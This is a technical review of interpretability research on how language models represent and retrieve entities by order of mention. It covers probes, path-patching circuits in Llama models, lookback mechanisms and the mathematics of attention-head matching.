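They suggest that the third design makes it harder to form order indexes. Its local layers have explicit positions but attend to only part of the text, while its global layers attend to all of it but have to infer positions. The probes partly support this. Accuracy for order fell by 12 percentage points at 16K, while a second probe, which predicted the object in each box, stayed about 99% accurate in every model.

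These probes could be using token position instead of the order index, because all the clauses follow the same template and a box's order index rises almost in step with its token position. Probe accuracy also tracks the models' behavior only loosely. With windows and RoPE everywhere, the 16K model's probe accuracy was 3 points lower than the plain RoPE model's, but its share of order-based answers was higher.

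The explanation also can't be that the window is too short for the test, because a window of 128 tokens covers nearly all of a 140-token list (twenty clauses of about seven tokens each). If the windows limit the order index, they probably do so through what the model learns from much longer training texts. Enouen and Galhotra attribute the effect to training and predict that it grows as the window shrinks relative to the context, but they haven't tested this.

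Three models combine attention with recurrent layers. A recurrent layer passes a state from each token to the next, so it could in principle keep a running count within a single layer. Granite-4.0-H 1B has NoPE in all its full-attention layers, yet its ratio was 0.60, just inside the RoPE range. The ratio was 0.59 for RecurrentGemma 2B and 0.72 for Qwen3.5 4B. But nearly half the answers from Granite and RecurrentGemma matched none of the three methods, so their ratios describe only part of the models' behavior.

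### Gains and losses in long texts

The design with NoPE is popular because it does well on long texts. Enouen and Galhotra tested the same small models on RULER, a set of 13 long-context tasks. Many of these tasks require the model to find key-value pairs hidden in unrelated text. They also built a task in which the text contains four keys of four words each, and the model has to return the value of only one. The scores below are percentages for the 16K models.

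| Task | RoPE | Windows, RoPE everywhere | Windows, NoPE in global layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER average | 47.1 | 47.2 | 58.3 |
| Return all values of one key | 35.0 | 44.0 | 80.8 |
| Return the values of several keys | 35.0 | 38.4 | 85.7 |
| Choose one of four keys, no shared words | 97.0 | 92.6 | 88.2 |
| Same, two shared words | 84.6 | 75.4 | 57.4 |
| Same, three shared words | 70.8 | 60.2 | 52.6 |

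The NoPE model was much better at returning everything relevant but worse at picking one key from several similar ones. Enouen and Galhotra attribute both results to the model's reliance on content, which helps it find relevant text but makes it more likely to confuse similar keys.

It is less clear why this trade-off occurs. To retrieve a value by order, a model first has to recognize the queried key in the text and get its order index, and similar keys should make that step harder too. The model with windows and RoPE everywhere had the highest ratio at 16K, yet it did worse than the plain RoPE model on every version of the four-key task. At 32K, about half of its errors contained none of the four values, which suggests a different kind of failure. The NoPE model gave a competing key's value in 82% to 94% of its errors at 32K, but the plain RoPE model did so in a similar share, 76% to 94%.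 Enouen and Galhotra also measured order-based retrieval only on short lists of boxes, so nobody knows how often these models use it in long texts.

### A link to the previous entity

A model could track the order of entities without numbering them. For example, Bob's tokens could encode that Alice came just before him. This is relative order, whereas an index such as "third" is absolute.

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found such a link in Qwen3-32B. They wrote 10,000 prompts that each describe eight characters in four sentences apiece. Every description implies one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. They trained a probe on the vectors at the periods in layer 45 of 64 to predict the traits of all the characters described so far.

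The probe contains several linear classifiers, called slots. For each character and token, a router decides how much each slot counts:

prediction = softmax(α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + ... + αₖzₖ)

Here z₁ to zₖ are the slots' scores for the 15 traits, and α₁ to αₖ are the router's weights, which add up to 1. If the model stored every character's trait in the same way, one slot would be enough. The probe was right in 29.7% of cases with one slot and 47.0% with two. Adding more slots after that improved accuracy by less, and four slots gave 56.3%.

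The first slot specialized in the character the text currently describes, and the second in the previous character. Their weights were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11), so a single token can carry both characters' traits without mixing them up. Accuracy was nearly perfect for the current character, high for the previous one and much lower for earlier ones, except the first, whose trait remained readable deep into the text.

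Bogdan and Lindsey then tested whether the model uses the link. In one prompt, Zed, Alice, Bob, Carol, David and Elaine appear in that order, and the question is who came after Alice. In a second prompt, Alice and Carol swap places, so the answer is David instead of Bob. They patched the tokens of Bob's and David's sentences from the second prompt into the first. This made the model more likely to answer David and less likely to answer Bob.

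Bob and David are third and fifth in both prompts, so if the model had found Alice's number, added one and looked up the next character, new vectors for Bob and David should have made no difference. They did make a difference, so the model must make some use of the link. It may also use an index, because patching Alice's and Carol's sentences had a large effect too.

The link seems to play no part in ordinary retrieval. When the model was asked whether anyone is tall, or what the tall character's name is, patching the next character's tokens had virtually no effect, although the probe could read the trait there. Patching the tall character's own tokens did change the answer. The link therefore can't replace the order index in the box task. It could still help to compute one, since a group with no predecessor is first and a group whose predecessor is first is second. But this would be a running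 count, which needs extra layers, and Bogdan and Lindsey found the previous character's identity and traits in this slot, not its number.

Another test used sentences in which two people share an object, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", followed by a similar sentence about drinks with the names swapped. These sentences seem to require two bindings on the token "food". Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance, and several much larger open models often failed, though most models were nearly perfect when four separate sentences gave the same facts. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled the shared object well, but nobody knows how.

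### A sense of place in a long text

*Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2026) studied order on a much larger scale. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B and 70B the whole of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, a novel of about 93,000 tokens, followed by two 50-word passages from it, and asked which passage came first. Over 296 pairs, accuracy was near chance for passages close together and reached at least 70% for those far apart. Ninety-seven people who had recently read the novel showed the same pattern. The models' accuracy hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the book in blocks of four sentences, so the plot doesn't explain their results.

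To find the source of this ability, Pink and colleagues ran PCA on the vectors of each attention head while the models read 60,000 random nouns. They then checked whether the first principal component also put passages from other texts in the right order, both when a passage first appeared and when it reappeared in the question. One head stood out in each model, in layer 8 of the smaller model and layer 14 of the larger. When a passage reappears, this head attends to the original and copies a signal of its place in the text to the new tokens.

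Removing this direction from the head's output at the two quoted passages reduced accuracy by 10 to 15%, to near chance. Strengthening it by a factor of 1.75 in the smaller model raised accuracy by up to 9%. In smaller tests with 8,000 tokens of context, removing the corresponding head lowered accuracy from 60% to 50% in Mistral-7B and from 65% to 60% in Qwen2.5-7B.

The signal doesn't depend directly on RoPE. Switching RoPE off in Llama-3.1-8B made the signal stronger and left its direction similar (cosine similarity 0.69). A model with random weights had little of the signal, so training seems to produce it. Small models without RoPE in their global layers represent order less well, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with the Llama result. Those models had sliding windows and were trained without RoPE in their global layers, while Llama has full attention throughout and was trained with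 RoPE. A model with full attention can infer position without RoPE because later tokens have more tokens before them.

This signal is closer to an absolute code than the link between characters is, because it places each passage on one axis that runs through the whole text. But it isn't a count of groups, since the direction also emerged with random nouns, which contained no clauses to count. The researchers scored only whether passages fell in the right order along the axis, so the results don't show that the model assigns each passage a definite place.

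The signal is probably too coarse for a list of boxes as well. When Llama-3.1-8B had to put four passages in order, removing the head lowered the rank correlation with the true order from 0.31 to 0.11 in a 25,000-word text, but only from 0.63 to 0.54 in a 500-word one. Other parts of the model must therefore produce most of the correlation in short texts, and a list of 20 boxes is even shorter than 500 words.

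### The missing computation

No study so far traces the whole computation that produces the order index, from the tokens that mark a new group to the index on "stone". *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), one of the closest, describes a circuit in a text-only model in which two tokens each find a position in the context and the model then matches the two, "effectively counting to the correct output". This explains a later step, in which the model uses positions it already has.

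The small networks that Li and Webb trained from scratch avoid the problem because every prompt has five tokens in the same order: a name, its attribute, a second name, its attribute and the name in question. The second pair is always at the third and fourth tokens, so a network can tag it by token position without counting. That may be why networks without attention did as well as transformers. A language model can't use this shortcut because the clauses in its input vary in length and filler can come before or between them.

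Researchers also don't know which tokens raise the count, whether the model computes the index in one layer or over several, or whether it reuses the same machinery when a prompt asks it to count. An experiment could patch the commas or periods between groups and check whether the index of every later group shifts up or down by one. If it did, the punctuation would carry the count, and researchers could look for the heads that read it.

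## The route from the question to the answer

The box prompt ends with "Box Z contains the", which gives the box's letter but not its place in the order. To retrieve "coffee" by order, the model has to work out that Box Z belongs to the first group, bring "first" to the last token, and use it there to find the right object. Two studies traced these steps, one with lists of boxes and the other with short stories.

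### Four groups of heads

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) looks for the attention heads that solve the box task in Llama-7B, an early Meta model with 32 layers of 32 heads each. The prompts list seven objects in seven boxes. The object comes before the box in the list but after it in the question. The reversed order prevents the model from finding the passage that matches the question and copying the next word.

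They found the heads by path patching. Ordinary patching changes a vector for every later part of the model that reads it. Path patching changes a head's output for only one reader, such as the final prediction or another group of heads. The new output comes from a prompt with random objects, boxes and question. If p is the probability of the right answer, the score of a path is

score = (p after patching − p before) / p before

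so a score of −0.5 means that the patch halved the probability. Over 300 prompts, Prakash and colleagues first looked for heads with a strong direct effect on the prediction, then for heads that strongly affect those heads, and so on back to the list. They ended up with four groups. The table shows them in the order in which information moves, with the coffee prompt as the example.

| Heads | Where they work | Layers | What they attend to |
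|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers (5) | "Z" in the list | 8–12 | The words of their own clause |
| Position detectors (20) | "Z" in the question | 1–13 | "Z" in the list |
| Position transmitters (7) | Final "the" | 11–19 | "Z" in the question |
| Value fetchers (40) | Final "the" | 14–29 | "coffee" |

The structure readers gather information about the clause at the "Z" token in the list. The position detectors copy this information to the "Z" in the question, and the position transmitters copy it from there to the last token. The information then enters the queries of the value fetchers, which makes them attend to "coffee" and copy that word into the prediction. Blocking attention between pairs of tokens revealed the same route. In the early layers, the last token needs to attend to the letter in the question, and in the later layers it needs to attend to the right object.

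This route is a little roundabout, because the model goes back to "coffee" itself. The "Z" in the list comes after "coffee", so it could hold a copy of the word for the heads to pass along instead. To go back to "coffee", the model needs a key that "coffee" can carry. The order index can serve as that key, but the letter Z can't, because it comes later. Ravulapalli and Chadha likewise note that an earlier token can hold an address for a value that the text supplies only later.

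The route also depends on content at its first step. The position detectors have to find the earlier "Z" among seven letters by recognizing the letter itself, because they don't yet have information about the order.

### How much the circuit accounts for

A circuit is a set of model components that together perform a task. Path patching ranks heads but gives no cutoff for inclusion in the circuit, so Prakash and colleagues started with 90 heads and dropped those that contributed less than 1%, which left the 72 in the table. Some heads work at more than one token and are counted more than once, so the table contains 67 different heads out of the model's 1,024.

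To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output and left all the MLPs intact. The circuit answered 66% of 500 prompts correctly, the same as the whole model. Random circuits of the same size got almost none right, and guessing among the seven objects would get 14% right.

They also removed one group at a time, both from the whole model and from the circuit:

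| Heads removed | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 66% |
| Structure readers | 58% | 46% |
| Position detectors | 4% | 2% |
| Position transmitters | 23% | 2% |
| Value fetchers | 19% | 0% |

The 72 heads are enough to do the task. But with the transmitters or the fetchers removed from both, the whole model does better than the circuit, so other heads must make up for some of the loss. Prakash and colleagues suggest that some of these are backup heads, which become active only when the usual ones fail.

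The position detectors are the hardest to replace, while the structure readers matter surprisingly little. Eight of the 20 position detectors cannot use the structure readers' output at all, because they are in layer 8 or below and the earliest structure reader is in layer 8. Information about order must therefore also reach the "Z" in the list by another route, perhaps through the MLPs, which this study did not examine.

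### Place, label or object

Attention patterns show which tokens heads attend to, but not what information they pass on. To find that out, Prakash and colleagues patched in the outputs of heads from a counterfactual prompt and designed three tests. In their illustration, the original list has a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and the question is about Box X. The counterfactual list has a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C.

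- If the counterfactual asks about Box B and the patched heads carry the object, the model will answer "cup", a word missing from the original.
- If the counterfactual asks about Box Y and the heads carry the label, the answer will be "pot".
- If the counterfactual asks about Box C and the heads carry the place, the answer will be "cross", because Box C is third in its list and the cross is third in the original.

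For each test, Prakash and colleagues used gradient descent to select the heads in each group that best produced the predicted answer. All 40 value fetchers passed the object test. Five of the seven transmitters and 14 of the 20 detectors passed the place test. On new prompts, the selected fetchers mainly carried the object, and the selected transmitters and detectors mainly carried the place. The transmitters therefore send the fetchers the place to read from, and the fetchers supply the word. None of the tests had a clear effect on the structure readers, so the researchers named these heads after their attention pattern.

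"Place" could still mean token position. To test this, they varied the wording of the counterfactual list and patched the selected transmitters again. The table shows how often the model then gave the object at the expected place.

| Change to the counterfactual list | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Filler text at the start | 35% |
| Filler text at the end | 34% |
| Extra words between object and box | 38% |
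| No commas between clauses | 38% |
| Extra clause at the end | 31% |
| Extra clause at the start | 25% |
| Three more boxes mentioned before the queried one | 20% |
| Queried clause says "is not in" | 18% |
| Queried clause names the box before the object | 16% |

Filler at the start moves every object to a later token, but the result is about the same as with filler at the end, so the model can't be using token position to find the object. An extra clause hurts performance more at the start than at the end, as it would if the model counts groups from the left. The expected answer in this test ignores the extra clause, so a model that counts it will choose the group one further on.

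The model doesn't seem to rely on commas to mark the groups it counts, since the 38% result for lists without commas is as good as any in the table. The last three rows show that the signal isn't a pure count of clauses either, because merely mentioning boxes disturbs it, and so does changing how the clause relates the object to the box. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the model counts the pairings of objects and boxes from the start while also keeping track of what each pairing means.

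Even the highest of these figures, 38%, leaves most answers unexplained, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the evidence for order in lists of seven as having low faithfulness. These figures are compatible with the circuit's perfect recovery of the model's accuracy, which shows that the circuit contains the right heads. The patching results test whether order describes what some of those heads carry. Patching a few transmitters may also be a weak intervention, because the rest of the last token's vector still comes from the original prompt.

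Experiments across models give better evidence that the fetchers use information from the transmitters. Two versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and Float-7B, answered 82% of the box prompts correctly. The original 72 heads alone gave 73% in Goat-7B and 72% in Float-7B. Prakash and colleagues then ran the original and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt and copied head outputs from the fine-tuned model into the original. Copying the transmitters' outputs raised the original model's accuracy substantially, and copying the fetchers' outputs raised it to the fine-tuned model's level. The original model can therefore use the fine-tuned transmitters' outputs, so fine-tuning seems to have improved an existing code instead of creating a new one.

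### A second look at the labels

Names such as "value fetcher" summarize what people saw across many prompts, and the 40 heads in a group may not all behave as its name suggests. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent to describe the heads in known circuits and compared its descriptions with the published ones. For several value fetchers, the agent's descriptions differed from those in the 2024 study, which shares four authors with the new paper. The researchers then retested all 40 heads on 500 prompts.

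A value fetcher should attend to the right object more than to any other token. Only 12 of the 40 heads did so in more than half of the prompts. Eleven of these are among the 22 heads in layers 14 to 19, and one is among the 18 in later layers. For five of the later heads, the word their output favored most was usually a wrong object from the list. Llama-7B gets about a third of such prompts wrong, so even a head that always determined the answer might not score 100%, but this doesn't explain why some heads scored below 20%.

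Most of the retrieval therefore seems to happen in a smaller set of heads around layers 15 to 19. Other heads may affect the answer in different ways. Haklay and colleagues also replaced each head's contribution with one from another prompt and counted how often the right answer's probability rose by at least one percentage point. This happened in at most 18% of prompts for any head, so no head regularly makes the right answer less likely.

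The evidence for the four groups as a whole was stronger. Haklay and colleagues swapped the weights of pairs of heads, reasoning that heads that do the same thing should be interchangeable. They then scored how much more interchangeable heads were within groups than between them, on a scale from −1 to 1. The published groups, which humans made, scored 0.17, random groups −0.24 and the agent's own groups −0.13 on average. The published groups therefore fit far better than chance, but still only loosely.

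Their study also found that a plausible account of this circuit is easy to guess. When they asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the circuit without giving it any experimental results, the model said it didn't know the circuit, then described a broadly similar process. So a plausible description is weak evidence that a label is correct.

Later work has found the same general structure. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used path patching on plain descriptions of boxes and found four corresponding groups of heads, including early heads at the box label that read the whole clause. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) reports that other groups of heads are involved when items are swapped.

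### Two lookbacks in one story

Prakash and colleagues (2025) use short stories about what people believe to trace order indexes. In one story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The prompt asks what Carla believes the cup contains and ends with "Answer:". In this story, each entity group consists of a character, a container and a drink. The stories draw on 103 characters, 21 containers and other objects, and 23 contents or other states.

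The researchers tested 15 models and analyzed the three that were right more than 80% of the time both on stories that state who can see whom and on stories that don't. On stories without such statements, Llama-3-70B-Instruct was right 95% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct 88% and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 96%. Most of the detailed results come from Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

One explanation for the models' behavior is a pattern called a lookback, which works much like a coat check. An attendant tears a numbered ticket in two, pins one half to the coat and gives the other to the guest, who later uses it to get the coat back. In a lookback, the ticket number is the source, a piece of information such as "second". The half pinned to the coat is the address, a copy of the source on an earlier token. The guest's half is the pointer, a copy on a later token. The coat is the payload, information stored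 next to the address. An attention head forms its query from the pointer and its key from the address. If they match, the head copies the payload to the later token.

This arrangement suits a model that processes a story before the question. The model can store items numbered by order of mention as it processes the story, then retrieve the right one when it reaches the question.

For the restaurant story, Prakash and colleagues propose that the tokens hold these order indexes:

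| Token | Its own index | Copies of other indexes |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | First character | |
| bottle | First container | |
| beer | First drink | First character, first container |
| Carla | Second character | |
| cup | Second container | |
| coffee | Second drink | Second character, second container |

When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies the indexes of the same words in the story to those tokens, and then to the final colon. In the researchers' pseudocode, this step is a dictionary lookup by name, so here too the model starts from content. The colon now holds the pointer "second character, second container". In the binding lookback, the model matches this pointer to the address at "coffee" and retrieves the payload, "second drink".

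The state at the colon now specifies the second drink but doesn't yet include the word for it. In the answer lookback, "second drink" serves as the pointer and again matches the index at "coffee". This time the payload is the word itself, rather than only its number.

### Testing the steps

Each experiment used 80 pairs of prompts. To test the answer lookback, Prakash and colleagues wrote a counterfactual prompt that swaps the order of the characters and of the containers, and names new drinks. Carla now comes first and fills her cup with tea. The researchers patched the vector of the final colon from this prompt into the original, one layer at a time.

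When the researchers patched at any layer from 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer", the first drink in the original story, as tea is in the counterfactual. If the colon had kept only the names Carla and cup, the model would have looked them up in the original story and answered "coffee". So in these stories the model followed the index rather than the names. After layer 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so the colon already held the finished answer. The change from index to answer therefore happens between layers 52 and 56 of the model's 80 layers.

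To test the binding lookback, they used a counterfactual with the same two sentences in reverse order, so that beer was the second drink. They replaced the vector at "beer" in the original with the one from the counterfactual, and did the same for "coffee". This swapped the two drinks' indexes without moving the words. The pointer for Carla's cup now matched "beer", so the model answered "beer". The effect was strongest in layers 33 to 38.

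That range is narrower than the theory suggests. The patched vectors also contain new indexes for the drinks, which the answer lookback doesn't read until layer 52 or later. So patching at layer 45, for example, should still make the model name the wrong drink. Prakash and colleagues don't discuss this. One possible explanation is that by then the colon also holds a pointer to "coffee" itself, of the kind that Gur-Arieh and colleagues later described.

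One experiment tests whether the address and the pointer come from the same source. The researchers patched the characters and containers in the story so that Carla and the cup carried "first" instead of "second". This alone changed nothing, because the address and the pointer both had the new number and still matched. But when the researchers also kept the drinks' vectors unchanged, the addresses had the old numbers while the pointer had the new one, and the model answered "beer". The effect appeared in layers 20 to 34, before the indexes reach the drinks.

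Another test used questions that pair a character with a container from a different group, such as what Bob believes the cup contains. Under the instructions, the correct answer is "unknown", because Bob didn't fill the cup and can't see what is in it. When the researchers changed only the index of the character in the question, the model named a drink instead. It therefore compares the character's index with the container's.

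They also checked that these effects don't require replacing whole vectors. From 500 samples they computed a set of perpendicular directions, much as PCA does, and trained a mask to select the few that mattered. If W projects a vector onto the selected directions, the patched vector is

h_new = W h_counterfactual + (I − W) h_original

Here I is the identity matrix. Only the selected part of the vector comes from the counterfactual. For the answer lookback, replacing only this part gave the same results as replacing the whole vector, as expected if the index occupies a low-rank subspace.

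In both of these studies, the index reaches the last token through the word in the question. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports a similar relay in vision-language models, which process images as well as text. In these models, 16 heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23, carry a pointer from the word for a shape to the final colon. Replacing what these heads read changed the answer to the predicted one in 87.5% of cases. When the researchers stopped these heads from attending to the text, the model kept its answer in 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they did the same to random heads from the same layers.

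### Beyond two characters and one template

With only two drinks, "beer" is both the first drink and the drink that isn't coffee, so an experiment that turns one answer into the other can't show that the model has a scale of first, second and third. Prakash and colleagues therefore repeated most of the experiments in Qwen2.5-14B with three characters, three objects and three states. They found the same two lookbacks, although three is still a short list.

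The template is another weakness, because it can put the first drink at the same token position in every story. A test on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories about beliefs, helps address this. In one pair, the answer to the original story was "almond milk", the second of its two states. The counterfactual came from an unrelated story whose answer, "thrilling plot", was the first of its states. Patching the final token in layers 33 to 51 changed the model's answer to "oat milk", the first state in the original. A raw token position from one story would be unlikely to point to the right words in the other.

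The final token encoded the order index in both BigToM and the other set of stories, but along different directions. The model therefore appears to reuse the method but not the exact encoding. It may also use the index for other purposes. When a story says that Bob can see what Carla does, the evidence suggests that the model retrieves Carla's character index and adds what she knows to what Bob knows, though the researchers call this part speculative.

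A subtler problem is that the three indexes in a group always agree, since the first character always uses the first container and produces the first drink. The edits to the drinks' vectors also changed the address and the payload together. The experiments therefore can't rule out a shorter route, in which, at the colon, the model takes "second" directly from Carla and the cup and uses it to find "coffee", without a separate index for the drink. Stories in which the second character fills the first container could distinguish the two routes.

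The answer is always the last entity in its group, so its token can store the indexes of the others. The binding lookback wouldn't work in this form if the question were who filled the cup, because "Carla" comes first. The 2024 study covers the reverse order, with "coffee" before "Z" in its prompts. The model gets the index from the later label and uses it to go back to the object. But that result comes from a much smaller model and a different task, so researchers have yet to compare the two routes within one model.

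## How an attention head matches one order index to another

In the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues found, a head matches a copy of the index "second" at the last token with another copy at the token that holds the answer. Patching shows that this match happens, but not how a dot product can produce it. A dot product grows with the size of the numbers as well as with their agreement, so a head matching "second" could easily give "seventh" a higher score.

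### Why one dimension is not enough

Suppose a list has seven items and the key of item i is simply the number i. The head is looking for item t, and its query is some number a that may depend on t. The score of item i is then

score(i) = a · i

If a is positive, the seventh item gets the highest score. If a is negative, the first item does, and if a is zero, all seven tie, so no query scores the fourth item above all the others.

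A second coordinate solves the problem. Let the key and query be

k = (i, −i²/2) and q = (t, 1)

The score becomes

q · k = ti − i²/2 = −(i − t)²/2 + t²/2

The last term is the same for every item, so the softmax ignores it. The other term is zero at item t and negative everywhere else, so attention peaks where it should. Leaving out the division by √d, the seven items receive these shares of the attention:

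| Item sought | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57% | 35% | 8% | 0.6% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| Fourth | 0.4% | 5% | 24% | 40% | 24% | 5% | 0.4% |

The fourth item gets less attention than the first because it has a close neighbor on each side. Even this idealized code is therefore least precise in the middle of a list, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues also measured imprecision in real models. Longer query vectors concentrate attention on the correct item. Multiplying the query by four raises that item's share to 79% for the fourth and 88% for the first. Placing items closer together spreads attention out. If 20 items were fit into the range that seven occupy here, the tenth would get only about 13%.

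*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of algorithms built by hand from transformer parts, contains the same lookup with both key coordinates doubled. It also gives a limit on the error. If the best score beats all others by at least γ, the attention weights of n items differ by at most 2ne^(−γ) in total from weights that are 1 for the best-scoring item and 0 for the rest. For the seven items above, multiplying the query by ten makes γ equal to 5 and the limit about 0.09.

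If the keys lie on a straight line, an attention head can't single out every item, however many dimensions the keys have. If the fourth key lies halfway between the third and the fifth, its score is halfway between theirs for every query, so it can't beat both. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) describes the general form of this argument for a language model's output layer, where a word whose weight vector lies inside the shape spanned by the other words' vectors can never be the most probable. That result assumes the layer has no bias, which is a fixed bonus or penalty for each word. In the seven-item example, −i²/2 acts as such a bias because every query multiplies it by 1.

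This limit is compatible with the single order axis that Dai and colleagues edited, because they edited the residual stream and the limit applies to the keys that a head computes from it. An MLP in an earlier layer could turn a straight-line code into a curved one, and so could the normalization that most models apply before attention. One construction in *The Transformer Cookbook* pairs each number with a constant, giving points such as (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 1). These points lie on a line, but scaling them all to the same length puts them on an arc of a circle, where each point has a larger dot product with itself than with any other point.

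Only the ratio of the two coordinates matters in this construction. That would suit the comma-counting head imagined earlier, because after c commas its total attention to the commas is c times its attention to the first token. But a real model normalizes the whole residual stream, and the order code is a small part of it, so the bend would be much weaker. The construction avoids this by first isolating the relevant coordinates in an extra step.

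*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence of a head aligning two numerical codes, though for a different task. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, determines when to break a line in fixed-width text. The model has to compare the current line's character count with the width of earlier lines. The vectors for these two quantities are only weakly aligned in the residual stream, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. One head's query and key matrices bring the similarity close to 1.

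This head matches a line width most closely with a slightly smaller character count, so it responds just before the line is full. Other heads use other offsets. Gurnee and colleagues also argue that if the count and width were each represented in one dimension, multiplying them would give a number that only rises as the count grows, with no natural threshold. A head that retrieves by order needs the same kind of alignment, but with an offset of zero.

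### Comparing matching and non-matching keys

Lee and colleagues developed contrastive covariance, a method for finding the directions in which a head's queries and keys match. To look for an order code, they take the query vector q from the last token of a prompt and two kinds of keys from the list. A matching key belongs to the box with the same order index as the query entity, while a non-matching key belongs to a box with a different index.

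They multiply every coordinate of the query by every coordinate of the key, which gives a table qkᵀ with d rows and d columns. The entries on its diagonal add up to the dot product, but the full table also shows which parts of the two vectors go together. They average the tables over many prompts, separately for the two kinds of keys, and subtract:

ΔC = average of qkᵀ for matching keys − average of qkᵀ for non-matching keys

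Anything that matching and non-matching keys have in common cancels out. What remains should be the part of the interaction that depends on whether the order indexes agree. (The averages aren't covariances in the strict sense, because the method doesn't subtract the means of q and k.)

The last step is a singular value decomposition, the same factorization that PCA uses:

ΔC = UΣVᵀ

Each column of U is a direction among queries, and the corresponding column of V is the direction among keys that it pairs with. Each singular value in Σ measures how strong a pair is. Lee and colleagues define the rank as the number of pairs needed to cover 99% of the sum of the squared singular values.

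The seven-item code from above shows how this works and where it can mislead. Its query has the coordinates t and 1 and its key has i and −i²/2, so the table has four entries. If every item is equally likely to be the target, their averages are:

| Entry | Matching keys | Non-matching keys | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| t times i | 20 | 15.3 | 4.7 |
| t times −i²/2 | −56 | −37.3 | −18.7 |
| 1 times i | 4 | 4 | 0 |
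| 1 times −i²/2 | −10 | −10 | 0 |

The query's constant 1 drops out because it doesn't depend on the target. Both remaining entries involve t, so the difference has rank 1, even though the keys need two dimensions for the lookup to work. The rank counts the independent ways in which queries and keys vary together, which can be fewer than the dimensions a head needs to read the code.

To validate the method, Lee and colleagues trained single attention heads with 8 or 16 dimensions on artificial data. Each of 16 items had two hidden features and a payload, and the head had to find the item whose features matched the query. When the head had room for both features, the method recovered the number of dimensions of each. In these heads, swapping both features between the correct item and another item moved all the attention to the other item.

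The method fails when the features need more dimensions than the head has. The head then packs them into shared directions, which is called superposition, and the recovered ranks are wrong. Accuracy often stays high even when this happens. The trained heads solved the task 99% of the time, except that accuracy dropped to about 85% when heads with 8 dimensions had to match features with continuous values. How often heads in real models pack features into shared directions this way is an open question.

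### Order and content in one head

For binding, Lee and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 3,000 prompts, each with nine objects in nine boxes and a question about which box holds one of the objects. They took the keys from the box letters. Each letter comes after its object in these prompts, so both content-based and order-based retrieval are possible. They kept the nine heads that attended to the right box at least 30% of the time, compared with 11% for a random choice.

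To isolate order, they asked about the same object in every prompt and shuffled the list. To isolate content, they copied each prompt and replaced the queried object with another, such as the jam with the pen, in both the list and the question. The matching key was the letter of the jam's box in the original, and the non-matching key was the letter of the pen's box in the copy. Both letters belong to the same box at the same place in the list, so the two keys differ in content but not in order.

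The order component usually had rank 2 or 3, and the content component rank 9 or 10. Both ranks leveled off as the researchers used more objects. Together the two components take up 11 to 13 of the head's 128 dimensions.

If the head had an unrelated label for each of the nine places, the order component would have rank 8. The lower rank suggests that the places share a few directions, as they would on a curve, and that neighboring places are easier to confuse than distant ones. Content has no such arrangement, since "jam" isn't between "hat" and "pen", so it makes sense that it needs more dimensions.

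In plots of the order component, queries line up with keys from the same place in the order. The first principal component separates keys from queries, and the next two arrange both by order. The plots also suggest that order takes up two dimensions in these heads, one more than the rank of the seven-item code. Plain PCA on the unprojected vectors also reveals order in the first few components, so order must account for much of the variation in these queries and keys. But plain PCA can't show where content is or how many dimensions order and content each have.

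The order contrast may not isolate order completely. Every order prompt asks about the same object, so the matching key always belongs to that object's box, and whatever distinguishes that key from the others can add one direction of content to the order component. A similar effect appears in another experiment in the paper, on heads that pick out all the fruits or all the animals in a list, where each contrast fixed the category in question and had rank 1.

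### Swapping parts of keys

The best evidence that the heads use these components comes from edits. In 1,000 new prompts, Lee and colleagues picked the right box and a random other box and exchanged their keys' coordinates within one component. If V contains the key directions of that component, the edited key of the right box is

k_new = k_right + VVᵀ(k_other − k_right)

and the other box's key changes in the reverse direction. Everything outside the component stays the same.

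Exchanging only the order component or only the content component moved some of the attention to the other box, and exchanging both moved most of it. Exchanging the same number of random directions had almost no effect. The researchers tested the order component with questions about objects they hadn't used to compute it, so a direction specific to one object can't explain the result.

Exchanging both the order index and the content moves more attention than exchanging either one, as expected if the head adds the two signals. After an order swap, the other box has the correct order index but the wrong content, and the correct box has the correct content but the wrong order index, so attention splits between them. Unlike in the artificial data, some attention stays on the correct box even after both swaps. The keys must therefore contain other information that helps the head and that neither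 contrast captured.

These experiments changed only the keys and measured only attention. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg edited both the queries and the keys, and also measured the effect on the model's answer. Each prompt lists three boxes with an object in each, swaps the contents of two, and ends with a question about one of the boxes. Oh and Demberg number the boxes in order of mention and call these numbers binding IDs, so their binding IDs can't be distinguished from order indexes.

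They averaged the queries and the keys for each number over 100 prompts and used the differences between these averages to shift a query, or the keys in the list, from one number to another. They applied these shifts to a group of heads that direct attention at the final colon. If the heads compare numbers, shifting either the query or the keys should redirect attention. Shifting the query and the original group's keys together should cancel out, because they match again. The table shows the average change, over 300 prompts, in the logarithm of the ratio of attention to the new group to attention to the original group.

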